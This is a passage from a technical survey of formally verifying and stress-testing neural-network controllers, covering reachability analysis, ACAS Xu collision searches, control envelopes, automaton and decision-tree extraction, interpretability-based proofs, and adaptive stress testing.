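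Researchers have tried several ways of describing more meaningful changes. One set of queries tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. The tools can prove most of these properties, but the movements are tiny, around a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree. Another set uses a much reduced version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, and tests whether at least one of its detection boxes still identifies the same object after small changes to the image. This is closer to what a driver needs, but each query still starts from one known picture.

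A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate images. In one example, a generator produces a picture of the road ahead from five numbers. One sets the distance to the vehicle in front, and the other four vary the surroundings. Researchers connect this generator to a network that estimates the distance from the picture, and verify the two as a single network with five inputs. This lets them write a property about the scene itself, which is that the estimated distance must be close to the one they set. Three tools solved all 21 queries of this kind.

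However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator's training photos contained no low sun or overturned lorries, its pictures probably won't either, and the proof will not apply to such scenes. The generator plays the same role as the model of the operator in the three-switch example, but there the engineer could list all eight switch settings and know that none was missing.

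Text raises the same difficulty. In one set of queries, the network has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated variations of each question, used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains them. The tools then checked every point in the box. Many of those points don't correspond to any sentence, and some rewordings of the question may fall outside the box. The tools do not verify the language model that produced the numbers.

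### Why larger control systems can be easier

VTT could check control logic with 10^61 reachable states, yet the best verification tools fail on some neural networks with under 80,000 parameters. Theoretical complexity does not explain the difference, because bounded model checking relies on SAT solving, which has the same worst-case complexity as network verification.

A likelier explanation is that control logic has structure a tool can reuse. Engineers build it from a small number of standard blocks, each of which usually reads only a few signals, and every cycle follows the same rules. Once a solver chooses a value for one signal, the rules often determine the values of others. In an ACAS Xu network, by contrast, each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Training sets the 2,500 weights between two neighbouring 50-unit layers without imposing any order or repetition.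 Fixing one unit's value usually narrows the possible values of many others slightly but determines few of them.

The decision diagram for 50 on/off variables stayed small because it only had to track whether an even or odd number of them had been on so far. Suppose instead that a unit multiplies each variable by a different weight, adds the results, and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. After 25 variables, there may be 2^25 (about 34 million) different running totals. Two totals can share a box only if every setting of the remaining 25 variables gives the same result for both. With irregular weights, a great many totals may need separate boxes.

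The difficulty of an exhaustive search depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Relusplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but has more units that switch between active and inactive within the region. α,β-CROWN left 49 queries unsolved in a set of 220 that included such networks. Developers can also make networks easier to verify by training them in ways that keep the bounds tight.

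Transformers, the design behind most language models, also multiply together numbers that each depend on the input, so they aren't linear even when the state of every ReLU is fixed. This complicates the search, as multiplication did for decision diagrams. To make the transformer queries manageable, the α,β-CROWN team replaced one standard component with a simpler one and used only two or three layers, while large language models have dozens of layers and billions of parameters. The simplified networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

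## Can a neural controller be verified together with the system it steers?

Suppose a tool has proved that a collision avoidance network always advises a turn when the intruder is directly ahead. In an encounter, the network advises "strong left", and the aircraft turns 3 degrees in the next second. From the new heading, the network advises "strong right", and a second later the aircraft is back on its old heading. If this repeats, the aircraft flies more or less straight into the intruder, even though every piece of advice satisfies the property.

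To rule this out, an analyst has to verify the closed loop, which is the controller and the physical system it steers, each reacting to the other over time. A feedforward network has no memory, but the closed loop has a state, because the aircraft's position and heading depend on all the earlier advice. The analyst therefore has to search sequences of events, as with the three switches, except that positions, speeds and headings vary continuously.

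### Following a set of states forwards

Most tools for this use reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states at once. The tool starts with every state the system might begin in and repeats three steps:

1. Bound the network's output over all the states in the set.
2. Calculate where the physics could take each of those states before the network's next decision.
3. Check whether the new set contains a forbidden state. If it doesn't, use it as the starting set for the next round.

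The exact set of reachable states soon becomes too complicated to calculate, so the tool encloses it in a simpler shape, such as a box. The box contains every state the system can reach and some it can't. If it never includes a forbidden state, the system is safe for the period covered. If it does, the result may be a false alarm.

The excess can grow with every round. Let x be a car's distance in metres to the right of the centre of its lane. Once a second, a network moves the car halfway back to the centre, so the correction is u = −x/2. Two ReLUs can compute this exactly:

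u = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x)

The car starts within 1 metre of the centre and has to stay within 2 metres. A tool that keeps only ranges stores the position x as between −1 and 1 and the controller's output u as between −0.5 and 0.5. It calculates that the new position, x + u, is between −1.5 and 1.5, because the ranges don't record that u is negative whenever x is positive.

| Seconds | Greatest possible distance from the centre (m) | Tool's bound (m) |
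|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 |

After two seconds, the tool can no longer rule out that the car has left its lane. Keeping the formulas solves the problem here, since x + u is x/2. In a larger system, the tool still has to bound undecided ReLUs with straight lines and approximate the physics. Each round adds a small error, which later rounds may enlarge.

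Splitting the starting set also helps for a while. If the tool divides the 2-metre starting range into 100 pieces and follows each one separately, its bound after ten seconds is about 0.6 metres. But each piece becomes 50% wider every second, so after 14 seconds the bound is outside the lane again. With 12 state variables instead of one, 100 pieces per variable would make 10^24 pieces.

### What current tools can prove

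Developers of these tools compare them at an annual competition, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 problems. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The largest systems have 12 state variables, and the longest period is 40 seconds. The table shows five of the problems.

| System | State variables | Period | Result |
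|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor drone reaching a set altitude | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach could not |
| Aeroplane staying level and on course | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it, but only for a smaller set of starting states |
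| Spacecraft docking below a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

In the docking problem, CORA's simulated runs look stable while its computed set grows rapidly, much as in the lane example. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which varies nonlinearly with distance. They suspect that the pole problem is difficult because its controller acts about 50 times a second, so errors can build up over some 500 rounds.

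A tool that can't prove a property for every specified starting state can sometimes prove it for a smaller set. JuliaReach succeeded on the drone after each of six starting ranges was narrowed from ±0.4 to ±0.004. That leaves a trillionth of the original set, so the proof does little to verify the drone as specified.

The way a network is trained can make the analysis much easier. In a problem where a robot has to steer around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to analyze a conventionally trained network, but only 2.3 seconds to analyze one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

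The verification result also depends on how the control loop is modeled. Three tools proved that a network swings a pendulum into the required range in time, while the fourth, immrax, found a violation. It models the network as reacting continuously, whereas the problem specifies a decision every 0.05 seconds, so the two results concern different systems and can both be right.

The problems were the same as in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues found that the tools solved essentially the same cases, although JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them.

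### Rounding the inputs

Much of the difficulty comes from having to bound a network's output over a continuous region. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) avoids this by adding a step in front of a collision avoidance network that rounds each of its five inputs to the nearest value on a grid. The grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each aircraft, which makes 860,672 possible inputs, so the network behaves like a table with that many entries.

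An analyst can run the network on all of these inputs. On one processor core, this took 0.4 seconds for a network with five hidden layers of 50 units and 0.9 seconds for one with seven layers of 100. The results are enough to check any number of single-step properties. ReluVal, a conventional verification tool, took 0.6 seconds to check a single property on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger one. Enumeration also avoids the rounding problems that produced false proofs in the verification competition, because the analyst can run the same code on the same kind of processor that the aircraft will use.

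The rounding step adds about 2% to the network's running time, but its effect on the advice is harder to judge. The directions on the grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, this moves the intruder's apparent position nearly 800 feet to the side, more than the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. Jia and Rinard did not simulate encounters with their own rounded networks. They rely on earlier simulations in which advice from the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively. A finer grid would reduce the error, but halving the spacing of all five inputs would multiply the number of combinations by about 32.

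### Searching backwards from a collision

Rounding the state can also make it possible to search the whole closed loop. Earlier analyses of the ACAS Xu networks followed sets of states forwards and covered only small sets of starting states. Stanley Bak, who worked on one of them, says in Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions* that it showed the limits of the approach's ability to scale. In the follow-up, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) rounded the state and searched backwards from collisions, much as a model checker works backwards from the states where an output is off.

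The conditions favoured the networks. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the advised aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for weak advisories and 3 for strong ones. The two aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. The advised aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

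The first grid divided positions into steps of 500 feet, speeds into steps of 100 feet per second, and headings into steps of 1.5 degrees. Four position cells cover the collision zone. Combining them with 11 speed ranges for the aircraft, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 possible last advisories and 2 cases for altitude gives 1,267,200 sets of collision states. In one altitude case the two aircraft are level throughout, and in the other they lose their vertical separation just as they meet.

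For each set, the search works as follows:

1. Take the last advisory and run the equations of motion backwards for one second. This gives exactly the states from which that turn leads into the set.
2. List the grid cells that overlap those states, and run the network on the rounded state of each cell. Do this for all five advisories that could have come before, since each uses a different network.
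3. Keep only the cells where the network really would have given the last advisory.
4. If no cells remain, nothing leads to this set of collisions. If a remaining cell has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. Otherwise, go back another second from the remaining cells.

The method doesn't need to bound a network's output, and it calculates each one-second step backward exactly, so the sets don't swell as they do in the forward analysis. Any path it finds leads to a real collision in the rounded system. To test the original networks, Bak and Tran took a starting point from the path and replayed the encounter without rounding. They made the grid finer and searched again if the aircraft missed each other.

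The search usually found a collision that also occurred with the original networks in under a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder was behind the aircraft, which was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, a slow aircraft received a turn advisory as soon as the intruder came into range but couldn't get clear in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or a "do not turn" advisory might prevent the second collision.

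In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees, so the angle jumps from one end of that range to the other when an intruder directly behind the aircraft drifts slightly to one side. That jump coincided with the change of advice, and Bak and Tran consider it a strong candidate for the root cause.

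They also obtained a proof for fast aircraft. With the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and a finer grid, the search checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and found no path to a collision. At 964 feet per second, it found a collision that also occurred without rounding.

The proof applies only to the rounded system, so the aircraft would have to fly with the rounding step installed. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in half a second, between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods for enlarging the sets could extend the analysis to continuous time.

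### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran then ran 150 million random encounters for each of the two altitude cases, under the same favourable conditions.

| | Level throughout | Losing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 150 million simulations | About 1,700 | About 7 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision found by the search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

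A developer with only the simulations might conclude that the networks endanger only slow aircraft. Given these figures, a random batch of 1.5 million encounters, the same number as in the original tests, would contain no collisions of the second kind about 93% of the time.

The two sets of simulations aren't directly comparable, because the original set sampled realistic manoeuvres and included sensor noise, while Bak and Tran sampled all speeds and directions evenly. The original set also had a different purpose, to compare the risk of collision with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause a few collisions that would not have happened without it, as the encounter with the intruder behind shows.

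### Checking only the states where the choice matters

In many states, an aircraft has so much room that a bad decision does no immediate harm. Genin, Papusha and colleagues used this to reduce the search in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (2021). They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of 16 units, for a simplified game in which two aircraft fly towards each other at the same horizontal speed and can only climb or descend. The intruder tries to hit the other aircraft, which can accelerate slightly faster vertically and must escape with as little change of altitude as possible.

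The team called a state critical if the aircraft can still guarantee its escape, but only by choosing the right acceleration now. If the network chooses correctly in every critical state, an aircraft that starts from a safe position always keeps a guaranteed escape and never collides. Checking a single step from each critical state is therefore enough to verify the whole encounter.

Genin and colleagues divided the game's three-dimensional state space into 23.2 million cells, of which 185,000 were critical. They translated the network into formulas and had a solver check each critical cell. The solver proved only 21,400 of them safe, about 12%, and more than 90% of the rest had a counterexample.

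Yet only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters ever entered a critical cell. In the other 90%, no decision by the network could have removed a guaranteed escape, so tests on those encounters would not have exposed the problem. The counterexamples are less alarming than collisions, because they show only that the network's decisions removed the guarantee of escaping the worst possible intruder, and an ordinary intruder might still miss.

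### A proof with no time limit

A proof that covers 40 seconds is of limited use for a car that may drive for hours. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, a method that removes the time limit. It uses a control envelope, a rule that specifies the acceptable actions in each state. The envelope comes with a proof that any controller that obeys it stays safe forever, so the analyst only needs to check that the network obeys it.

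In a simplified version of their car-following example, a car is closing on a vehicle that drives at a constant speed. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so at a closing speed of v metres per second it needs v²/10 metres to stop closing. When v is 10, that is 10 metres. The controller decides once a second. If the car coasts for a second at this speed, the gap shrinks by 10 metres and the car still needs another 10 to brake, so coasting is acceptable only if the gap is more than 20 metres, and at 15 metres the car has to brake.

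The envelope permits any action that keeps the gap longer than the braking distance until the next decision. Full braking always qualifies, so there is always a permitted action. The proof for unlimited time uses induction, as it did for the repaired switch logic. The gap starts out longer than the braking distance, and every permitted action keeps it longer. To extend the proof to a network, a verifier has to show that the network chooses a permitted action whenever the gap is longer than the braking distance. This is a single-step property, and the verifier doesn't have to simulate the car's motion.

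Such properties contain terms like v², but most verification tools accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curve of each nonlinear term between straight lines, pass the simplified problem to an ordinary verifier, and check any counterexamples against the original curve. Because a ReLU network is linear in each region where the same units are active, the exact check involves only the network's few inputs. Their method needed 19,000 queries for an aircraft example, while splitting the property into linear cases in the obvious way could have produced 39 trillion.

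That example uses eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, one for each previous advisory, with 270 ReLUs in each. The envelope consists of the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. The team considered only intruders in level flight and left out "clear of conflict" advice. The two networks that take over after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each.

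In one counterexample, the network advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, then switches to advising a descent, and six seconds later the aircraft have a near mid-air collision. If the envelope is as strict as in the 2015 ACAS X proof, some of the other counterexamples may be less serious, because a later advisory could still correct them. But the two networks that passed also had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

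The team also trained a network to steer an airship through random gusts. It performed very well on average, and only verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely combinations of gusts could make it fail.

VerSAILLE works only if someone has already proved a control envelope safe. Control engineers had done much of that work for car-following and collision avoidance. The largest networks the team had verified this way had 270 units.

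### An industrial controller and the safety standards

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has tried verification on a controller for a real plant, the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider. The towers can use a controller that chooses its actions by solving an optimisation problem, and engineers trained a neural network to imitate it. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) studied how to verify such a network when it runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the standard type of industrial control computer. They compared a network verifier, a theorem prover, CERN's own model checker for PLCs, and ordinary testing. The network was not yet in use when CERN described the study in *BE ICS activities*, an undated set of slides.

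The study did not settle whether the towers stay within safe temperatures over time. Fink, Adiego and colleagues reviewed this and related work in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (2025), and say that all the properties were relations between the network's inputs and outputs. One property was that some input makes the network output a fan speed in a given range. General model checkers can express properties of the whole feedback loop, but in CERN's experience they can't handle large networks.

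The review also looks at functional-safety standards, which set out how engineers should show that a protective system is reliable enough. The main one for the process industry, IEC 61511, covers systems that act automatically to keep a plant safe, but as of 2025 it did not address using neural networks in this role. Three newer documents address machine learning: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 5469 on AI and functional safety. According to Fink and colleagues, these documents recommend formal verification for high-risk systems, but ISO/IEC 5469 is a technical report, which offers guidance, not requirements.

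## Can a compact model be extracted from a neural network?

Even the best verification tools can handle only small control networks. Another approach is to derive a simpler model from the network, such as a short list of states or rules, and search that instead. Researchers have done this for small networks that process sequences, play games or compare numbers. But a simpler model omits some of the network's behaviour, which may include its response to the rare trigger.

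### State machines from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each symbol. It works somewhat like the three-switch controller, but its state consists of dozens or hundreds of continuous values. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) looked for small state machines, or automata, that accept and reject the same strings as a given network.

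They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* reconstructs an unknown automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query returns whether the unknown automaton accepts a given string. An equivalence query returns whether a proposed automaton matches the unknown one and, if it doesn't, gives a string that only one of them accepts.

For example, suppose a network accepts any string of a's and b's that doesn't contain two a's in a row. It accepts the empty string, "a" and "b", so L* first proposes an automaton with a single state that accepts everything. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "aa". Adding an "a" to the empty string is therefore harmless, but adding one to "a" is not, so these two strings must lead to different states. L* now uses membership queries to fill in a table:

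| String | Accepted? | Still accepted after another "a"? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | 1 |
| a | yes | no | 2 |
| b | yes | yes | 1 |
| aa | no | no | 3 |
| ab | yes | yes | 1 |
| aaa | no | no | 3 |
| aab | no | no | 3 |

Strings with the same answers share a state, so the new automaton has three states. The next equivalence query finds no difference, so the algorithm stops.

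A membership query is easy to answer by running the real network on the string. An equivalence query is probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it. They divide the network's continuous state space into regions and treat each region as one state of a rough second automaton. The search follows both automata in parallel until they classify a string differently, then runs the network on that string. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise the rough automaton is wrong, so the search splits one of its regions and starts again.

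On seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states, the extraction method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. In 54 further experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered the exact language 36 times. In one case, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. As Weiss and colleagues point out, agreement between the two automata the method compares doesn't prove that either one matches the network.

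The method also found faults in networks that had passed their tests. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. But it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. The search found each in less than four seconds, while random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 correct answers can't rule out an error rate of one in 670. Even that limit applies only to strings like those in the test, where the invalid strings were valid addresses with up to nine small edits.

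The search found real faults, but it did not extract a usable model from this network. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states that classified the training strings little better than random guessing, and the next round ran out of time.

### Decision trees from control policies

A decision tree chooses an action by asking a series of yes/no questions, such as "is the ball's horizontal position below 12?". Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained trees to imitate control networks and then verified the trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

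1. Run the system with the network in control, and record each state and the action the network chooses.
2. Train a tree to predict these actions.
3. Run the system with the tree in control. For each state it reaches, record the action the network would have chosen.
4. Add these examples to the data and train a new tree. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the best tree.

Step 3 is necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in states the network never visited. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a bad action would lose more reward. The weight is the total reward expected if the network acts from that state, minus the total expected if it first takes the worst possible action. On the Atari game Pong, a VIPER tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a tree from a similar method without the weighting needed 7,967.

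| Task | Tree size | What the team proved |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong, with one paddle and three walls | 31 nodes | After a repair, the paddle never misses the ball |
| Keeping a pole upright on a cart moving to the right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, using simplified physics |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 nodes | The system returns to balance after a small disturbance, using approximate physics |
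| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | At five chosen points, small changes to the inputs don't change the action |

The strongest result is for toy Pong, where a decision tree replaced a network with 600 neurons, according to a poster by Bastani and colleagues. The proof shows by induction that the paddle never loses the ball, because a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. It covers every starting position and a continuous range of speeds, with no time limit.

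The first attempt at the proof failed. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may swing back and forth and miss it. The team fixed this by adding one question to the tree, and found that a slightly longer paddle would also have worked. Each check took about five seconds.

The other results are more limited. The team couldn't prove that the Atari tree never loses, because it had no equations for how the game behaves. The balancing proof used a tree that copied a conventional controller, because neither the original network nor the tree extracted from it was stable.

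### Proofs from a network's mechanism

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to prove things about it without checking every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much work this saves. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much each number contributes to the output.

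The team examined the model's weights and found a simple mechanism. The attention head gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. If a sequence contains 50 and 40, the 50 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as the 40, so it dominates the output.

There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so the team could run them all and measure the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30. Suppose the model is right for every sequence that contains 50, ends in 30, and has no numbers other than 50, 30 and 12. Suppose the same is true with 7 in place of 12. Then the model must also be right for the original sequence, which contains both 12 and 7. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at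 most three different numbers.

An even shorter proof also uses the finding that larger numbers get more attention. It treats all the much smaller numbers as a group and assumes the worst case for them.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (run every sequence) | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.92% |
| Attention takes a weighted average | 34 million | 95.3% |
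| Larger numbers also get more attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

So the shorter proofs guarantee less, and some of the 102 methods Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed almost nothing. This is because the weights only roughly follow the mechanism, and nobody has a short explanation of how the small deviations combine. The proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, which in one case gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models whose weights followed the mechanism more closely. They suggest that future work could settle for the typical combined error instead of the worst case, an idea that also underlies attempts to estimate failure probabilities from a network's internals.

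A guarantee that covers 95.3% of sequences leaves about 790,000 that might fail. An engineer could run the model here on all of them. But a language model has 10^5,000 possible prompts, and testing the remaining 4.7% would be as impossible as testing them all.

### Attempts on larger models

Gross and colleagues had to work out their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of a few features. In principle, the same procedure turns any crosscoder into a proof. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, it gave meaningful bounds for individual layers but none for the whole model. For now, compact proofs may be more useful for measuring how good an explanation of a network is, as described in *Evaluating Explanations*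 (2025).

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to approximate a one-layer transformer with an automaton that assigns each string a number, such as its probability. The method needs the model's output for every possible combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of two tokens for each part, that is about 10^20 outputs.

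A transformer may also fail to learn a small automaton when one would suffice. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports on transformers trained on three languages defined by small automata. The transformer's internal activity clearly separated the automaton's states for two of the languages but did not fully separate them for the third, where at most 98.3% of the predicted symbols were valid.

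Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, simplified the problem by extracting a separate model for each input. They studied a four-layer version of the language model GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, that plans how to manufacture a part. There are only 7,840 possible part descriptions. The extracted model keeps every next token with a probability of at least 0.5%, groups the rest into a single "low probability" state, and cuts off any path whose total probability falls below one in 10,000. A model checker then calculates how likely the plan is to break a rule, such as doing the finishing work before shaping the part.

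The team extracted and checked 37,554 of these models from eight versions of the network. Training shrank the extracted models from an average of 934 states for a version trained on 1% of the data to 16 for one trained on 10%, because the better-trained network spread its probability over fewer alternatives.

Researchers still use decision trees. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from networks that control several communicating agents and verified the trees with a model checker. Others verify the trained network directly, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes.

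### What an almost perfect copy can miss

Farooq and Iqbal's trees agree with the networks 97.9% of the time, so they disagree on about 21,000 decisions in every million. If a network makes one dangerous decision in a million, that decision could easily be among the 21,000, and proving the tree safe would then not reveal the dangerous decision. Farooq and Iqbal also tested the networks and report that the properties verified on the trees held there too, but testing can miss a rare failure even when a tree has been verified.

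If a compact model never fails and disagrees with the network on a fraction d of inputs, the network's failure rate is at most d. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3 billion comparisons with no disagreements to show this way that the network fails less than once in a billion inputs. An engineer with 3 billion realistic inputs could run the network on them and check directly for failures, without extracting a compact model.

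The copy can also have faults that the original network lacks. In toy Pong, the paddle missed the ball when the tree controlled it, but the network handled the same situation correctly. Bastani and colleagues note that they could not know whether the network had other failures.

One solution is to deploy the tree instead of the network. The proof then applies to the controller that is running, and the network's hidden faults no longer matter. Rounding a network's inputs to a grid works for the same reason, since the rounded version is the one deployed. The proof still depends on the physics model, as it would for any controller.

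Replacing the network with a tree has drawbacks, however. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's approach produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4% lower than the network. A tree also needs suitable inputs. The Atari network took the screen image as input, while its tree used seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. Another program has to extract these numbers from the image, and if that program is a neural network, it needs verifying too.

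If the network remains the controller, the compact model can only be used to find possible failures, and an engineer has to replay each one on the network. Weiss and colleagues' method does this replay automatically, so "25.net" is a real fault even though the 134-state automaton was useless.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Spieker and colleagues' method shows how much weaker, because it keeps track of the probability it discards. If the extracted model breaks a rule with probability p, and the discarded paths have a total probability of q, then the network's true probability P of breaking the rule satisfies:

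p ≤ P ≤ p + q

Any violation in the extracted model is real, because every path in it is also a path in the network. But if p is zero and q is 1%, the network might still break the rule up to 1% of the time. The method discards the least likely paths, and a rare failure would be among them. Keeping more of these paths reduces q but makes the model larger.

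## How are failures found when exhaustive search is impossible?

If a system is too large to search exhaustively, and a simplified copy might leave out the rare failure, engineers can run the real controller in a simulator and steer the runs towards failure. They call this falsification. It works even when they can't see the software's internal workings, because they only need to observe what happens in each run. Any failure they find is a real counterexample, at least in the simulator, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

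### Measuring how close a run came to failure

An ordinary test gives a pass or a fail. When failures are rare, almost every run passes, so the results don't help choose what to test next. Falsification instead gives each run a number that measures how close it came to violating the property being tested.

Take the property that two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision. If r(t) and h(t) are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet at time t, a suitable score for a run, using the limits of 500 and 100 feet, is:

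ρ = min over t of max(r(t)/500, h(t)/100) − 1

The maximum is there because either distance alone can keep the aircraft apart, and the minimum picks out the most dangerous moment. The score is negative if there was a near mid-air collision. Here are three made-up runs that differ only in how sharply the intruder turns:

| Intruder's turn | Horizontal distance at the worst moment (ft) | Vertical distance (ft) | ρ |
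|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree per second | 1,500 | 200 | 2.0 |
| 2 degrees per second | 900 | 150 | 0.8 |
| 3 degrees per second | 400 | 90 | −0.1 |

The first two runs pass, but the falling score suggests trying a sharper turn, and the third run fails. The same translation works for other properties written in temporal logic. "And" becomes a minimum, "or" a maximum, "always" a minimum over time, and "eventually" a maximum over time.

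A standard optimisation algorithm can then minimise the score. Simulated annealing, for example, makes random changes to a run and sometimes accepts one that raises the score, so that it doesn't get stuck too early. A badly chosen score will steer any of these algorithms toward the wrong runs. If ρ used only the horizontal distance, the search could settle on a run in which one aircraft passes 5,000 feet above the other.

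### Looking for the likeliest failure

The run with the lowest score may be too far-fetched to be useful. For example, a simulated driver can always swerve into the path of an oncoming car too late for any controller to prevent the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. They developed the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system whose table of advice Jeannin and colleagues had compared with proven safe regions.

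The simulator contains two or three aircraft, each with its own copy of ACAS X, and advances one second at a time. The starting positions for two aircraft come from a statistical model of US air traffic, built from radar data, and stay fixed during a search. The search controls the *disturbances*, the random events in the simulation. In these experiments, they were the pilots' own choices of speed, climb and turn. Once ACAS X issues an advisory, the pilot carries on as before for five seconds and then follows it perfectly. The pilot takes three seconds to respond to later changes in the advice.

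The search receives a reward at each step, and tries to make the total as large as possible:

- If the run ends in a near mid-air collision, the reward is a constant, R_E, which is zero or more.
- If the run ends without one, the reward is −d, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest.
- At every other step, the reward is log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s.

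The search adds logarithms because this is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. Suppose two runs both end in failure, one after events with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other after events with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01. The first sequence has a probability of 0.01 and its logarithms add up to −4.6. The second has a probability of 0.0025 and a total of −6.0, so the search ranks the first higher. A near miss by 800 feet would incur a penalty of 800, so the search looks for a failure first and then for a more likely one.

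The choice of closeness measure can greatly affect how quickly a search finds failures. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a driving example in which the search controls a pedestrian at a crossing and the errors in the car's sensors. Penalising the final distance between pedestrian and car moves the pedestrian towards the car early in the search, which makes collisions much quicker to find.

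### Searching through random seeds

The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X to Lee's team as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search couldn't save a promising situation and return to it later. Lee and colleagues got around this using the simulator's random number generator, which always produces the same "random" values when started from the same number, called a seed. If the search chooses one seed for each second, it can return to any earlier situation by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds.

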